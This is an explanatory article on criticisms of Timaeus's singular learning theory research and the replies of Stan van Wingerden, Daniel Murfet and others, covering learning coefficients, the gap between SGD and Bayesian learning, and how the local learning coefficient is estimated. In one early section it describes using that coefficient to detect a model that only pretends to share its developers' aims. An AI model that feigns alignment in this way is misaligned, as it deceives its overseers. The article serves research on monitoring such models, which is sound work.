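# Criticisms of Timaeus's singular learning theory approach, and the replies of Stan van Wingerden and his colleagues

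## What does Timaeus claim, and what is Stan van Wingerden's part in it?

Timaeus is an AI safety research organisation that studies how neural networks develop internal structure during training. Its main tool is singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his students in Japan have developed over about twenty years. Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus on 22 October 2023. They had a $142,000 grant and a research agenda called developmental interpretability, which Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had established. The agenda's premise is that much of a network's structure forms in distinct episodes during training, and that researchers who can detect those episodes could build evaluations that stop dangerous capabilities or values from developing.

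Timaeus has since grown to about twenty people, according to a job notice from the spring that named two main programmes (Timaeus, 2026). In "spectroscopy", the group uses a trained network's weights to look for structure inside it. In "patterning", it reweights the training data to steer which structures form. Both programmes rest on SLT and the sampling methods that the group has used from the start, so doubts about SLT or those methods also apply to the newer work.

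Van Wingerden came to the group more from engineering and business than from mathematics. He has a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Timaeus's founding announcement lists his job as operations and finances, and a Timaeus job notice shows he still held it in early 2025. By spring 2026 he was Director of Engineering, with the research engineers reporting to him and most research scientists reporting to Murfet. Later that year he joined the founding team of Resolution, a larger alignment nonprofit. He also co-authored some of the group's experimental papers, including *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) and a paper on how far language models can be compressed (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues,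 2025).

Van Wingerden has written few replies to critics himself. He and Hoogland wrote the October 2023 post that made the case for the group's central measurement, before most of the criticism had appeared. In December 2024 he posted a short experimental result on a small network in *Stan van Wingerden's Shortform*, with a remark on why the theory might not have been expected to fit it. Murfet is usually the one who answers theoretical objections. He wrote most of the long arguments in comment threads, especially those under a critical post by the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, which Timaeus recommended to readers in its first progress report.

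### Gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers nearly always set them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They start from random values, measure the loss (a score of how badly the network predicts) on a small batch of data, shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat many thousands of times. At any moment the network has one setting of its parameters, so training traces a path through the possible settings.

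Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings, and reweights each setting by how probable it makes the observed data. The result is the Bayesian posterior, which is diffuse when there are few samples and concentrates on settings that predict well as samples accumulate. Learning in this sense means that the distribution changes as the number of samples n grows, whereas in SGD it means that a single point moves along a path as the number of steps grows. Watanabe's theorems are about the posterior, but Timaeus wants to draw conclusions about networks trained with SGD.

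Textbook statistics describes the posterior well for regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameter settings always produce different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. The second condition means roughly that every small change of the parameters changes the predictions at a measurable rate. The posterior of a regular model narrows to a bell curve around one best setting. A model that fails either condition is singular.

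Neural networks plainly don't meet these conditions. For example, a ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron, passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into it and halving the weights going out leaves the network's behavior unchanged. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet agreed with the podcast host, Filan, that this would be a boring technicality if networks had no other degeneracy, meaning ways to vary the parameters without changing the function. The symmetry is the same everywhere, and a mathematician could factor it out. SLT interests Murfet because networks do have further degeneracy, and its amount and kind vary across parameter space.

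A toy model with two parameters shows how irregular this can get. The model computes a·b·x, and the correct answer is always zero. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines. At the crossing point, one can change either a or b freely, but changing both at once makes the output wrong, so no bell curve fits the region around that point.

### The learning coefficient

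SLT measures degeneracy by volume. Choose a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, approximately as

V(ε) ~ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. (In some cases, the crossing lines among them, the law has an extra factor, a power of the logarithm of 1/ε.) A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, which leaves more room near the minimum. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the same exponent for the neighbourhood of one particular setting, such as a trained network.

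Three loss functions of two parameters, each with its minimum at the origin, show the range:

| Loss | λ | Shrinkage of the volume when ε falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | about 100 times |
| w1⁴ + w2⁴ | 1/2 | about 10 times |
| w1²w2⁴ | 1/4 | about 3.2 times |

The low-loss region in the first row is a disc of radius √ε, so its area is πε. In the second row it is a rounded square whose width scales as the fourth root of ε, so its area is proportional to √ε. The third loss is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a star with long arms. Reducing ε makes the arms thinner but not shorter.

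In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) use the functions in the last two rows, w1⁴ + w2⁴ and w1²w2⁴, to argue that flatness is the wrong thing to measure. Researchers had often judged the simplicity of a solution by the flatness of the loss around it, which they read off the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At the origin, every entry in both functions' Hessians is zero, so a volume formula based on curvature gives infinity for both. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the zeros, which makes the result finite but still the same for both functions, even though their true volumes scale quite differently. Hoogland and van Wingerden add that a majority of the Hessian's eigenvalues are often zero in real networks, so the problem also arises outside contrived examples.

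λ works as a kind of effective parameter count. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. If a model has ten parameters but the loss near some minimum looks like a sum of only eight squares, then two directions are free and λ is 4. Lau and colleagues also read it in terms of information: λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting when one halves an already small tolerance. And they prove that a smooth, invertible relabelling of the parameters leaves it unchanged, as one would want of a measure that is supposed to describe the solution and not the coordinates. For a large network nobody can calculate λ exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling settings close to the trained one.

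### Free energy and phase transitions

Watanabe's central result connects λ to what a Bayesian learner prefers. Take a region of parameter space, add up the prior weight of every setting in it multiplied by the probability that the setting gives to the data, and take the negative logarithm of the total. This is the region's free energy F, and the region with the lower free energy holds more of the posterior. For large n,

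F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region and the logarithm is natural. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, give the full version, which has a smaller log log n term and a remainder. For regular models, λ = d/2 turns the formula into the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. The charge for complexity in a singular model can be far lower than its parameter count would suggest.

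The two terms grow at different speeds, so which solution has the lower free energy can depend on n. Suppose solution A has loss 0.10 and λ = 5, while solution B is more accurate but more complex, with loss 0.09 and λ = 20. B's loss term is 0.01n smaller than A's, but its complexity term is 15 log n larger. At n = 1,000 the free energies are about 135 for A and 228 for B, so practically all of the posterior is at A. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 15 log n, at n of about 14,400. Above that, B has the lower free energy.

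The switch is abrupt because the odds between the two regions are the exponential of the difference in free energy. The posterior favours A by about 25 to 1 at 14,000 samples, but favours B by more than 300 to 1 at 15,000. With 7 per cent more data, nearly all the posterior probability has moved to a different kind of solution, and this jump is a Bayesian phase transition. It requires a trade-off between loss and λ. If B had the lower value of both, the formula would favour it at every sample size.

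This calculation leaves out constants, which can matter. A penalty of 10 against B would push the crossover to roughly 15,500 samples, and at small n an omitted term could eliminate a predicted transition. Murfet told Filan that nobody controls the lower-order terms in the formula, so until someone checked, it was reasonable to doubt that the predicted jumps would appear even in toy systems.

Deep learning researchers use "phase transition" more loosely, often for any stretch of training in which the loss falls steeply between two plateaus. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two senses in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. In a dynamical transition, the SGD path stays for a while near one critical point of the loss (a place where the gradient vanishes), then moves near another. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior shifts as n passes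 a critical value. Neither kind of transition implies the other by definition, and much of the dispute over Timaeus's programme is about how often they occur together.

### The claims of October 2023

Hoogland and van Wingerden built a case for AI safety on this mathematics. They want to know whether two models that behave alike on a set of tests will also behave alike elsewhere, or whether one of them is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Comparing weights doesn't help, because very different weights can implement the same function, and comparing behaviour would take an astronomical number of inputs. They propose comparing the models' LLCs instead, because the LLC depends on the solution and not on its description. They call it "arguably the correct measure of model complexity" and write that, apart from the loss itself, it is the most principled way to compare models, because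 it was derived from a theory rather than invented for the purpose. Two models with different LLCs differ in kind, but the comparison is inconclusive if their LLCs agree.

For a network trained with SGD, that strong claim depends on the link between SGD and the posterior, because the theorems that justify λ are about the posterior. At one point the post does not separate the two, and states without qualification that neural networks are "intrinsically biased towards simpler solutions". A commenter objected that the mathematics showed this of Bayesian learning and used almost nothing about networks. The reply narrowed the claim to singular models in the Bayesian setting and called the extension to SGD an expectation with good empirical support.

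In the post, Hoogland and van Wingerden claim that the LLC can reveal transitions during training that don't show up in the loss. The loss averages performance over possibly thousands of subtasks, so a new internal mechanism that helps with one of them can appear suddenly and barely change the average. They expected such "hidden" transitions to be common in larger models, but at the time they had clear examples only in simplified systems. Four months later, Timaeus reported finding some in a language model with three million parameters. These transitions were not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps, and the group began to call them "developmental stages" instead.

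The safety argument also depends on how much of the risk comes from sudden changes. Hoogland and van Wingerden wrote that they thought most of it did, whether these were undesired changes to a model's values or capabilities during training or changes in its behaviour in response to particular inputs. A commenter asked why dangerous capabilities should arrive in jumps, when a mechanism might just as well strengthen gradually. The reply was that not all of them would, but that the ones that do are harder to anticipate and so are the place to start. This is a reason to study the jumps first, but it doesn't establish how much of the danger they account for. When they announced Timaeus, its founders wrote that the strongest critique they knew was that nobody had shown how common phase transitions are, or whether they make a good target for alignment work.

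Outside critics have objected that theorems about a Bayesian posterior in the limit of unlimited data do not necessarily describe networks trained by SGD. They have also questioned whether estimates of the LLC are reliable in large networks, and whether the research would do much to make AI safer even if the science is sound.

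## Does a Bayesian theory of unlimited data apply to networks trained by gradient descent?

Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, listed the gap between SGD and the posterior among SLT's important open problems three years before Timaeus existed. But the criticism that drew the longest replies from Murfet does not depend on this gap. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that SLT would fail to explain why networks generalise (do well on data they have not seen) even if they were perfect Bayesian learners. He mentions the SGD objection only to disagree with it, because gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments.

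### Theorems that cover good and bad learners alike

A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 images of handwritten digits in a vast number of ways, and most of these would do badly on new images. Training usually finds one that does well. SLT's answer, as Skalse reconstructs it, is that the posterior comes to favour regions with low λ, and that low λ goes with simple functions, which tend to generalise. He accepts the first step as a theorem about unlimited data and rejects the second. His counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four:

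f(x) = θ1 + θ2θ3·x + θ4θ5θ6·x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10·x³ + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15·x⁴

The 15 parameters produce only five coefficients, so the model is singular and SLT applies to it. Suppose the training data is the single point (1, 1). Infinitely many polynomials pass through it, including x² and x⁴, and a sensible learner would pick a simple one. Skalse argues that this learner favors complicated ones, because near a complicated solution the parameters can move in more directions without changing the function than they can near a simple one.

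He gets this from counting directions and does not calculate λ for any of the polynomials. Such counts can be misleading. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, calculates λ for a family of losses that includes w1²w2², which is zero along two crossing lines. The loss stays zero along two directions at the crossing and only one elsewhere on the lines, yet λ is 1/2 in both places. Only the power of the logarithm in the volume law differs.

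Murfet replied that he wasn't sure, without more thought, which polynomial had the lower λ, but that his argument didn't depend on it, since one could surely build some model in which the function that looks simpler has the higher λ. In his view, λ measures how much it takes to refine an almost correct setting, which differs from the length of the shortest program that computes the function (its Kolmogorov complexity), though he thought the two were related.

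He then split the puzzle into two questions: (i) how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, and (ii) why neural networks in particular do. He thought SLT came close to resolving (i), if one could justify the infinite-data limit, the step from the posterior to SGD and some technical hypotheses. On (ii) he called the existing results "far from resolving" the question. Few of them were specific to neural networks, and those few covered tanh, shallow ReLU and deep linear networks. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism and that he "could not have described it better".

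Murfet still thought that SLT made (ii) more tractable. Watanabe's theorems give a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data, in one version, as roughly

G(n) = L0 + (λ + ν)/n

where L0 is roughly the loss of the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second quantity from the theory. The question becomes why all three are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was a real reduction but preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly. By his account a randomly chosen setting is exponentially more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, and SGD picks more or less at random among the settings that fit the data. A commenter pointed out that the mathematics behind the first claim only limits how much weight complex functions can get. That limit holds for polynomial fits too, so it can't be what sets neural networks apart.

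Skalse and Murfet also agreed about the publicity. Skalse objected to a post by Hoogland that equated complex singularities with simpler functions, and simpler functions with better generalisation. He also objected to Liam Carroll's post *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. Murfet defended most of the technical content, but he had met people, at a meeting in Berkeley and elsewhere, who believed that SLT had settled (ii), and he called the criticism of the messaging fair. Carroll replied that hardly anyone had heard of SLT when he wrote, so it was reasonable to get readers' attention first and add the qualifications further down. Murfet thought the value of SLT was in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse thought it would probably help there too. So the criticism applies to a claim about generalisation that Murfet was willing to give up, and mostly doesn't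 affect developmental interpretability.

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that SLT abstracts away from both the prior and the map from parameters to functions. In a response that a commenter posted under the piece, he said that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and that map, so it is odd to accuse the theory of ignoring the map. The polynomial example works only because λ depends on how the polynomial is parameterised. He added that SLT does have a result about generalisation, since the Bayesian error is about λ/n for large n, and suggested that Skalse's real complaint was that deep learning researchers want to know something else.

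Forré is right about the definition, and Skalse's sentence is wrong as written, but a weaker form of Skalse's conclusion holds. Watanabe's theorems give the consequences of whatever λ the map produces, but they don't imply that a neural network's map produces a low λ for the functions people care about.

One commenter sketched how an argument of that kind might go. Suppose a network with three neurons generates the data and a network with four neurons learns it. The spare neuron can duplicate another and gradually take over its output, or sit idle while half its weights vary freely, and each of these freedoms lowers λ. Data from a four-neuron network would leave no such freedom. Simple data therefore gets a low λ, provided that "simple" means "computable by a small network". Skalse replied that the commenter had assumed what needs explaining, that small networks are a good match for the world.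 He conceded that his polynomial was pathological and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks, but he denied that the mathematics shows this connection.

### How much data is enough?

Skalse's other main objection was to the infinite-data limit. Classical learning theory already explains why a learner generalises when data is unlimited. In yes-or-no classification, for example, suppose a learner minimises its training error and has a finite VC dimension d, a measure of how many different labellings it can produce. With on the order of d/ε² samples, its error will very probably be within ε of the lowest it could achieve. The unexplained part is why networks do well with much less data than that, and a commenter noted that networks do far better in practice than the classical bounds guarantee. Skalse agreed, and said he had meant only the case where data is plentiful.

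Murfet called the validity of the asymptotics "an empirical question, not something that is settled at the blackboard". He and his colleagues had been pleasantly surprised by how well the free energy formula worked at fairly small sample sizes in the toy-model experiments of Chen, Lau and colleagues. He left open whether the formula is useful for understanding large models trained on the amounts of data that language models use.

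Dmitry Vaintrob, who has measured learning coefficients in small networks, thinks the answer is mostly no. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he grants that networks learn in a roughly Bayesian way and that SLT's formula is right for any fixed network given enough data. But he worries about how much data that takes. The theorems hold the number of parameters fixed while the data grows, whereas real networks have enormous numbers of parameters. In the worst case, the required sample size is exponential in some power of the parameter count, so for realistic models he finds "SLT is mathematically correct" to be "true but boring".

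He also points out that a tiny imperfection can remove a singularity. For example, a single parameter w with loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4. If an imperfection changes the loss to w⁴ + 0.0001w², the second term dominates very close to zero, and λ becomes 1/2, the value for a regular model. The two terms are equal at w = 0.01, where each is one hundred-millionth. A posterior based on n samples can resolve differences in loss of about 1/n, so a learner with far fewer than a hundred million samples would behave as if λ were still 1/4. The value 1/2 is correct in the limit of infinite data, but the learner never gets close to that limit. Real networks are full of such imperfections, for instance where a network approximates an exact algorithm with smooth activation functions. For these networks, Vaintrob expects the strict infinite-data answer to be close to the regular one, and the interesting behaviour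 to occur at sample sizes that the theorems don't cover.

He acknowledges that worst cases are often much worse than typical ones, so he offers two cases where he thinks the prediction fails. The first is a network that learns modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock). Mean field theory, an analysis borrowed from physics, treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from one fixed distribution, and experiments confirm its predictions. In the relevant regime, the leading term of the free energy comes from the spread of those draws, which contributes roughly a fixed amount per neuron, and no singularity controls it. The term's coefficient is also irrational, whereas λ must always be rational.

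Vaintrob's second case is a two-layer linear network that learns to write a matrix as a product of two others. SLT makes a useful prediction here if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches space in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, they tend to shrink gradually, with the i-th proportional to i to the power of about −0.3 to −0.5, and there is no clear gap between large and small values. He reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, whatever the cutoff. This case is more damaging than the first because real weight matrices show this gradual decay. However, he leaves out most of the calculation, and he extends the result to real networks only by assuming that this linear problem fairly represents part of their training.

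He still takes Timaeus's experiments seriously and praises several of them. He thinks they measure thermodynamic quantities, such as free energy and heat capacity, that make sense for any Bayesian learner, and that singularities aren't needed to explain them. If he is right, the measurements are still valuable, but the LLC doesn't have the special authority that Hoogland and van Wingerden claimed for it in 2023.

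### Van Wingerden's grokking experiment

Van Wingerden's most direct contribution to this argument is a quick take from December 2024. He trained a small network that groks, which means it first memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise, and he estimated its LLC throughout training. He found that the estimate closely tracked the loss on test data, even though he computed it from the training data alone. The code builds on earlier measurements by Nina Panickssery and Vaintrob in *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*.

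Van Wingerden called this unsurprising in one way, since λ/n is the leading term of a Bayesian learner's generalisation error. But he also found it "quite surprising", because the theorem does not cover his experiment: SGD is not Bayesian learning, training steps are not samples, and the Bayesian generalisation error averages over the whole posterior, while his test loss came from one trained network. He concluded that the LLC clearly tracked generalisation anyway, and took that as "a positive sign" for applying SLT to networks trained by SGD.

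A commenter asked how well cruder measurements would do, such as the L2 norm of the weights (their overall size) or the average log-probability the network gives its training data. Someone else then ran nearly the same experiment a few times, training on all the data at once instead of in batches, and reported similar results each time. They said they wouldn't be surprised if many different metrics captured the process, because the training of such a small model "doesn't contain so many bits of interesting information". Another participant made the same comparison and concluded that the LLC and the weight norm measure basically the same thing in this setup.

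The LLC and the weight norm can move differently in other models. According to a further reply, SLT gives no general reason for the two to agree, because the weight norm enters the free energy only through a constant term, while λ multiplies log n. The reply's example was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Late in training, its LLC estimate fell while its weight norm rose. This is a reason to prefer the LLC in general, but it does not make the grokking result evidence for the theory. If the weight norm tracks test loss just as well in that experiment, the LLC's match with test loss could come from the ordinary pressure towards small weights that training often includes. One participant in the thread recalled that this kind of explanation seemed enough to account for grokking.

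### Deriving the link from the dynamics of SGD

Murfet told Skalse that he probably saw a bigger gap between Bayesian learning and SGD than Skalse did. Another commenter went further, arguing that a sharp distinction between the two was needed to explain why networks sometimes memorise modular addition when a general solution is available. The reply was that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so a Bayesian learner would sometimes learn it too, and the important question is whether SGD does so at a different rate.

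Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, made a comparison of this sort and proposed a theory to go with it. They model SGD late in training as a particle that diffuses through a porous material such as soil, with the low-loss settings as the pores. In open space such a particle's distance from its starting point grows as the square root of time. Late in training the weights move more slowly than that, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker put down to the shape of the low-loss region. They describe the region with λ and with a spectral dimension d_s, which measures how quickly SGD spreads through it. The distance should then grow as time to the power d_s/2λ. If the process settles down, the probability of finding SGD at a setting w is proportional to

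exp(−L(w)/D)

where L is the training loss and D is an effective rate of diffusion that depends on λ, d_s and a chosen length scale ξ. A Bayesian learner with m samples instead weights each setting by its prior times exp(−m·L(w)). The two expressions have the same form, so raising the first to the power mD and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. Statisticians call a distribution rescaled in this way tempered.

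The derivation requires large batches, a small learning rate, a region where λ is roughly constant, and a steady state for SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that λ tends to be constant away from phase transitions. The requirement of a roughly constant λ matters a great deal for Timaeus, because its programme is largely about what happens when a network moves between regions with different λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also say that their equation does not fully account for the sudden jumps in the weights that they saw in grokking runs with small batches, so it can't explain van Wingerden's result either.

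The proof also assumes, on what looks like weak grounds, that SGD's noise can be replaced with noise of equal strength in every direction. The actual noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. The proof justifies the replacement by showing that the difference becomes arbitrarily small as the learning rate shrinks. But the noise itself shrinks at the same rate, so the difference may not become small relative to the noise. This matters because the formula for the steady state divides by the noise.

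To test the formula, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons from 500 random starting points on 512 samples of a standard toy problem, two interlocking crescents of points. They sorted the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of the approximate posterior. One cluster held a larger share of the runs than of the posterior. After tempering, the two distributions nearly coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions) of 0.009. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they chose ξ by checking which values made the theoretical distribution fit the observed one. They also started the posterior sampler from solutions that SGD had already found, those with the lowest loss and lowest LLC, so the test could not have revealed parts of the posterior that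 SGD never reaches.

The tests on larger models are weaker still. The theory requires d_s to be no greater than λ, and this held for three small language models and three image models. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker obtain d_s by fitting the growth of the distance the weights travel and multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ, so the inequality holds whenever the exponent is at most one half, whatever λ is. The result confirms that the weights move slowly but does not show whether λ is the reason. In the image models the exponent was 0.004 or less, so the distance grew by at most about 3 per cent over 2,000 steps. The distance correlated strongly with λ under plain SGD, but not under Adam, a popular alternative.

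Larsson's analysis is more rigorous, but its result is more limited. He keeps the dataset fixed, adds equal noise in every direction and studies what happens as the learning rate goes to zero. In that limit the network can only move among settings with zero training loss. In the star-shaped example from the table of learning coefficients, w1²w2⁴, λ away from the crossing is 1/2 on the line w1 = 0 and 1/4 on the line w2 = 0, where the valley has a wider floor. If a network starts on the first line, noise keeps pushing it slightly up the sides of its valley. The gradient that brings it back also pushes it towards the crossing, with a force that grows without bound as it gets closer. When it arrives, it moves onto the second line and stays there. Larsson's analysis suggests that, in general, the network moves to regions of lower and lower λ and does not return.

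This mechanism needs no posterior and no growing dataset, which makes it the best theoretical reason so far to think that λ matters for SGD itself. It also bears on a doubt raised by Skalse, who described a landscape in which a random walk rarely comes near the most singular point. He noted that SLT excludes this example only because it requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. On an analytic version of the landscape, he wrote, the walk would tend to get stuck at the most singular point. Larsson's calculation for w1²w2² is consistent with this, since the walk follows one of the lines to the crossing and stops. But his results depend on the loss being analytic, and he says that networks with non-analytic activations, such as ReLU, would need a separate theory.

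Larsson lists other gaps. He has not proved that the noisy process converges to the limit he describes, or that its movements within separate regions join into a single path. The noise in real SGD is not equal in every direction. His λ belongs to the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theorems use the loss on the whole population the data comes from. Nobody has rigorously connected the two.

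For now, the defence of applying SLT to trained networks is mostly empirical. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on AI alignment, grants that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable parameters under the posterior, but argues from experiments that SLT has been a useful guide to how structure forms inside networks. Most of those experiments rely on LLC estimates, so the argument depends on how accurate those estimates are.

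## Can the local learning coefficient be measured reliably in large networks?

Researchers estimate a local learning coefficient (LLC) by perturbing a trained network and recording how much its loss rises, a method that comes from Lau and colleagues. Timaeus published devinterp, a software library for running this method, and outside groups also use it. Van Wingerden is the library's first-named author.

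### How the estimator works

The procedure starts at the trained weights, w*, and moves them in many small steps. Each step combines a pull down the gradient of the loss, a pull back towards w* that grows with distance like the pull of a spring, and some random noise. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). If it works, the settings it visits are roughly a sample from the posterior near w*. One averages the loss over those settings, subtracts the loss at w*, and rescales:

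estimate = (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

With n = 1,000,000, the factor n/log n is about 72,400. If the samples' average loss is 0.002 higher than the trained network's, the estimate is about 145.

The same factor sets how strongly the sampler is pulled toward low loss relative to its random movement. Physicists would call it an inverse temperature, and papers often write it as nβ. In a direction where the loss rises with the square of distance, the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. A direction where the loss rises with the fourth power contributes 1/4, and one where the loss stays constant contributes nothing. These values match each direction's contribution to λ, so an estimate of 145 is what 290 quadratic directions would produce.

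### What the method's advocates conceded in 2023

Hoogland and van Wingerden listed most of the practical problems themselves in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*. The true λ depends only on the network and its data, but the estimate also depends on the number of samples, the step size and the strength of the spring that holds the sampler near its starting point. If the network is not at a minimum, the sampler can find settings with much lower loss than the starting point. The estimate is then negative, which makes no sense for a measure of complexity. They called the method "a research tool, not a plug-and-play observable printing press" and told readers to expect tedious tuning and the occasional infinite value.

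Later users have had similar trouble. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that SGLD needed tuning just to be numerically stable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the temperature is also hard to choose. A larger nβ keeps the samples closer to w* and reduces the bias, but the sampler moves less and the average gets noisier. The bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(nβ), so raising nβ from 30 to 72,400 would still leave about 30 per cent of the original bias.

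Hoogland and van Wingerden cared less about whether the estimate was unbiased than about whether it ranked models correctly, so that a network with a higher λ also got a higher estimate. A correct ranking would be enough for many purposes, such as telling whether a network became simpler during part of training. But the claim that the estimate ranks networks correctly is still an empirical one, and it can fail if the error differs between the networks.

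A commenter objected to the starting point because, in spaces with very many dimensions, training is more likely to reach saddle points, from which the loss falls in some direction, than true minima. The reply was that this is an open question. In practice, estimates seemed sensible even at some saddles whose downward directions don't show up in the second derivatives, but "the theory hasn't caught up yet". This gap matters particularly for developmental interpretability, which measures networks in the middle of training.

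### Does the estimate track the complexity of an algorithm?

Even an accurately measured LLC might not capture what people mean by the complexity of a network's algorithm. The post *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* credited SLT with "pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms". A commenter thought this overstated and asked for the best evidence that the LLC increases with the complexity of the algorithm. The commenter also asked whether anyone understood a model's circuitry well enough to assign it a complexity.

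The reply was that free energy is, in a sense, the definition of complexity for a learned algorithm, and that the remaining question was whether SGLD gets close to the right value in a reasonable time. It linked a paper that had checked this. Another participant objected that the only large models in that paper were deep linear networks. They found measurements on bigger nonlinear networks promising but not yet robust, and couldn't tell whether the cause was SGLD's settings or a more fundamental problem. The appeal to a definition doesn't help much either, since the commenter was asking whether that definition agrees with an independent judgement of complexity, and the reply gave only one example of this, modular addition.

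Panickssery and Vaintrob made those measurements at a hackathon in October 2023. They trained networks with roughly 500 to 8,000 neurons to add numbers modulo a prime p. In theory, λ should grow in proportion to p for a network that has learned the general method. For a network that has to memorise a random table, λ should grow with the number of entries, roughly as p². The estimates followed both patterns, although the memorising networks fitted theirs less well above p = 25. The absolute values for the generalising networks were off by less than a factor of two, whereas Panickssery and Vaintrob had expected them to be off by more than a factor of ten.

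They also found that networks with four to seven separate circuits for the task had estimates within about 10 per cent of each other. SLT can explain this, whereas a Hessian-based count would be expected to grow with the number of circuits or fall to zero. So the estimate tracked the algorithm in one well-understood case. But modular addition is unusually symmetric and has only p² possible inputs, and Panickssery and Vaintrob acknowledged both limits. Vaintrob has since become more doubtful about what the estimate means. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he writes that in the regimes of interest it doesn't approach a limit, even approximately, in the way SLT predicts.

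### Tests against known values

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its parameter space is highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its exact LLC, which Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) used to test samplers in *From Global to Local*. They generated random problems in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters and with up to 40 layers, and ran five samplers on 100 problems per class.

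Every sampler reached an average error of about zero at some step size, but with plain SGLD a significant fraction of the runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from network to network. They also ranked pairs of networks correctly more often. Their advantage was less clear in the smallest class.

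Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump orders of magnitude above d/2, the highest value λ can have. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, without an obvious warning.

The two adaptive samplers also began to rank networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This is the best support so far for the fallback aim of 2023. It is weaker evidence that the absolute values can be trusted, because Hitchcock and Hoogland had to know the answer to see which step size gave zero error. RMSPropSGLD's failures show when a step size is too large, but not when it is too small. The test was also easier than real use because every run started exactly at a perfect solution, which training a language model never reaches.

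Nobody has proved that these samplers converge on such networks. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so the assumption fails once there are two layers, which is also when degeneracy appears. An algorithm closely related to SGLD, but using exact gradients, provably diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

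Exact values now exist for some very small nonlinear models too. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm that computes λ exactly for models with two parameters whose loss behaves like a polynomial, and they propose using its results to calibrate samplers. They applied it to small networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, and found that λ can fall as layers are added. Two-parameter models are not typical of deep learning, but they are useful as a second kind of reference because Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that linear networks may not show every form of degeneracy.

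Exact LLC values are still scarce for ordinary nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds that also apply at singular points, where an earlier formula could be far off. These bounds can show that an estimate is too high, but not that it is too low.

### The Pythia language models

No formula gives the LLC of a transformer, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for an indirect check in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. If a network's weights can vary a lot without much harm to its performance, storing them approximately should do little harm too. A higher LLC means there is less room for such variation, so the network should be harder to compress. They tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of openly available language models with checkpoints saved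 throughout training. Van Wingerden ran the first searches for sampler settings and managed the experimental infrastructure.

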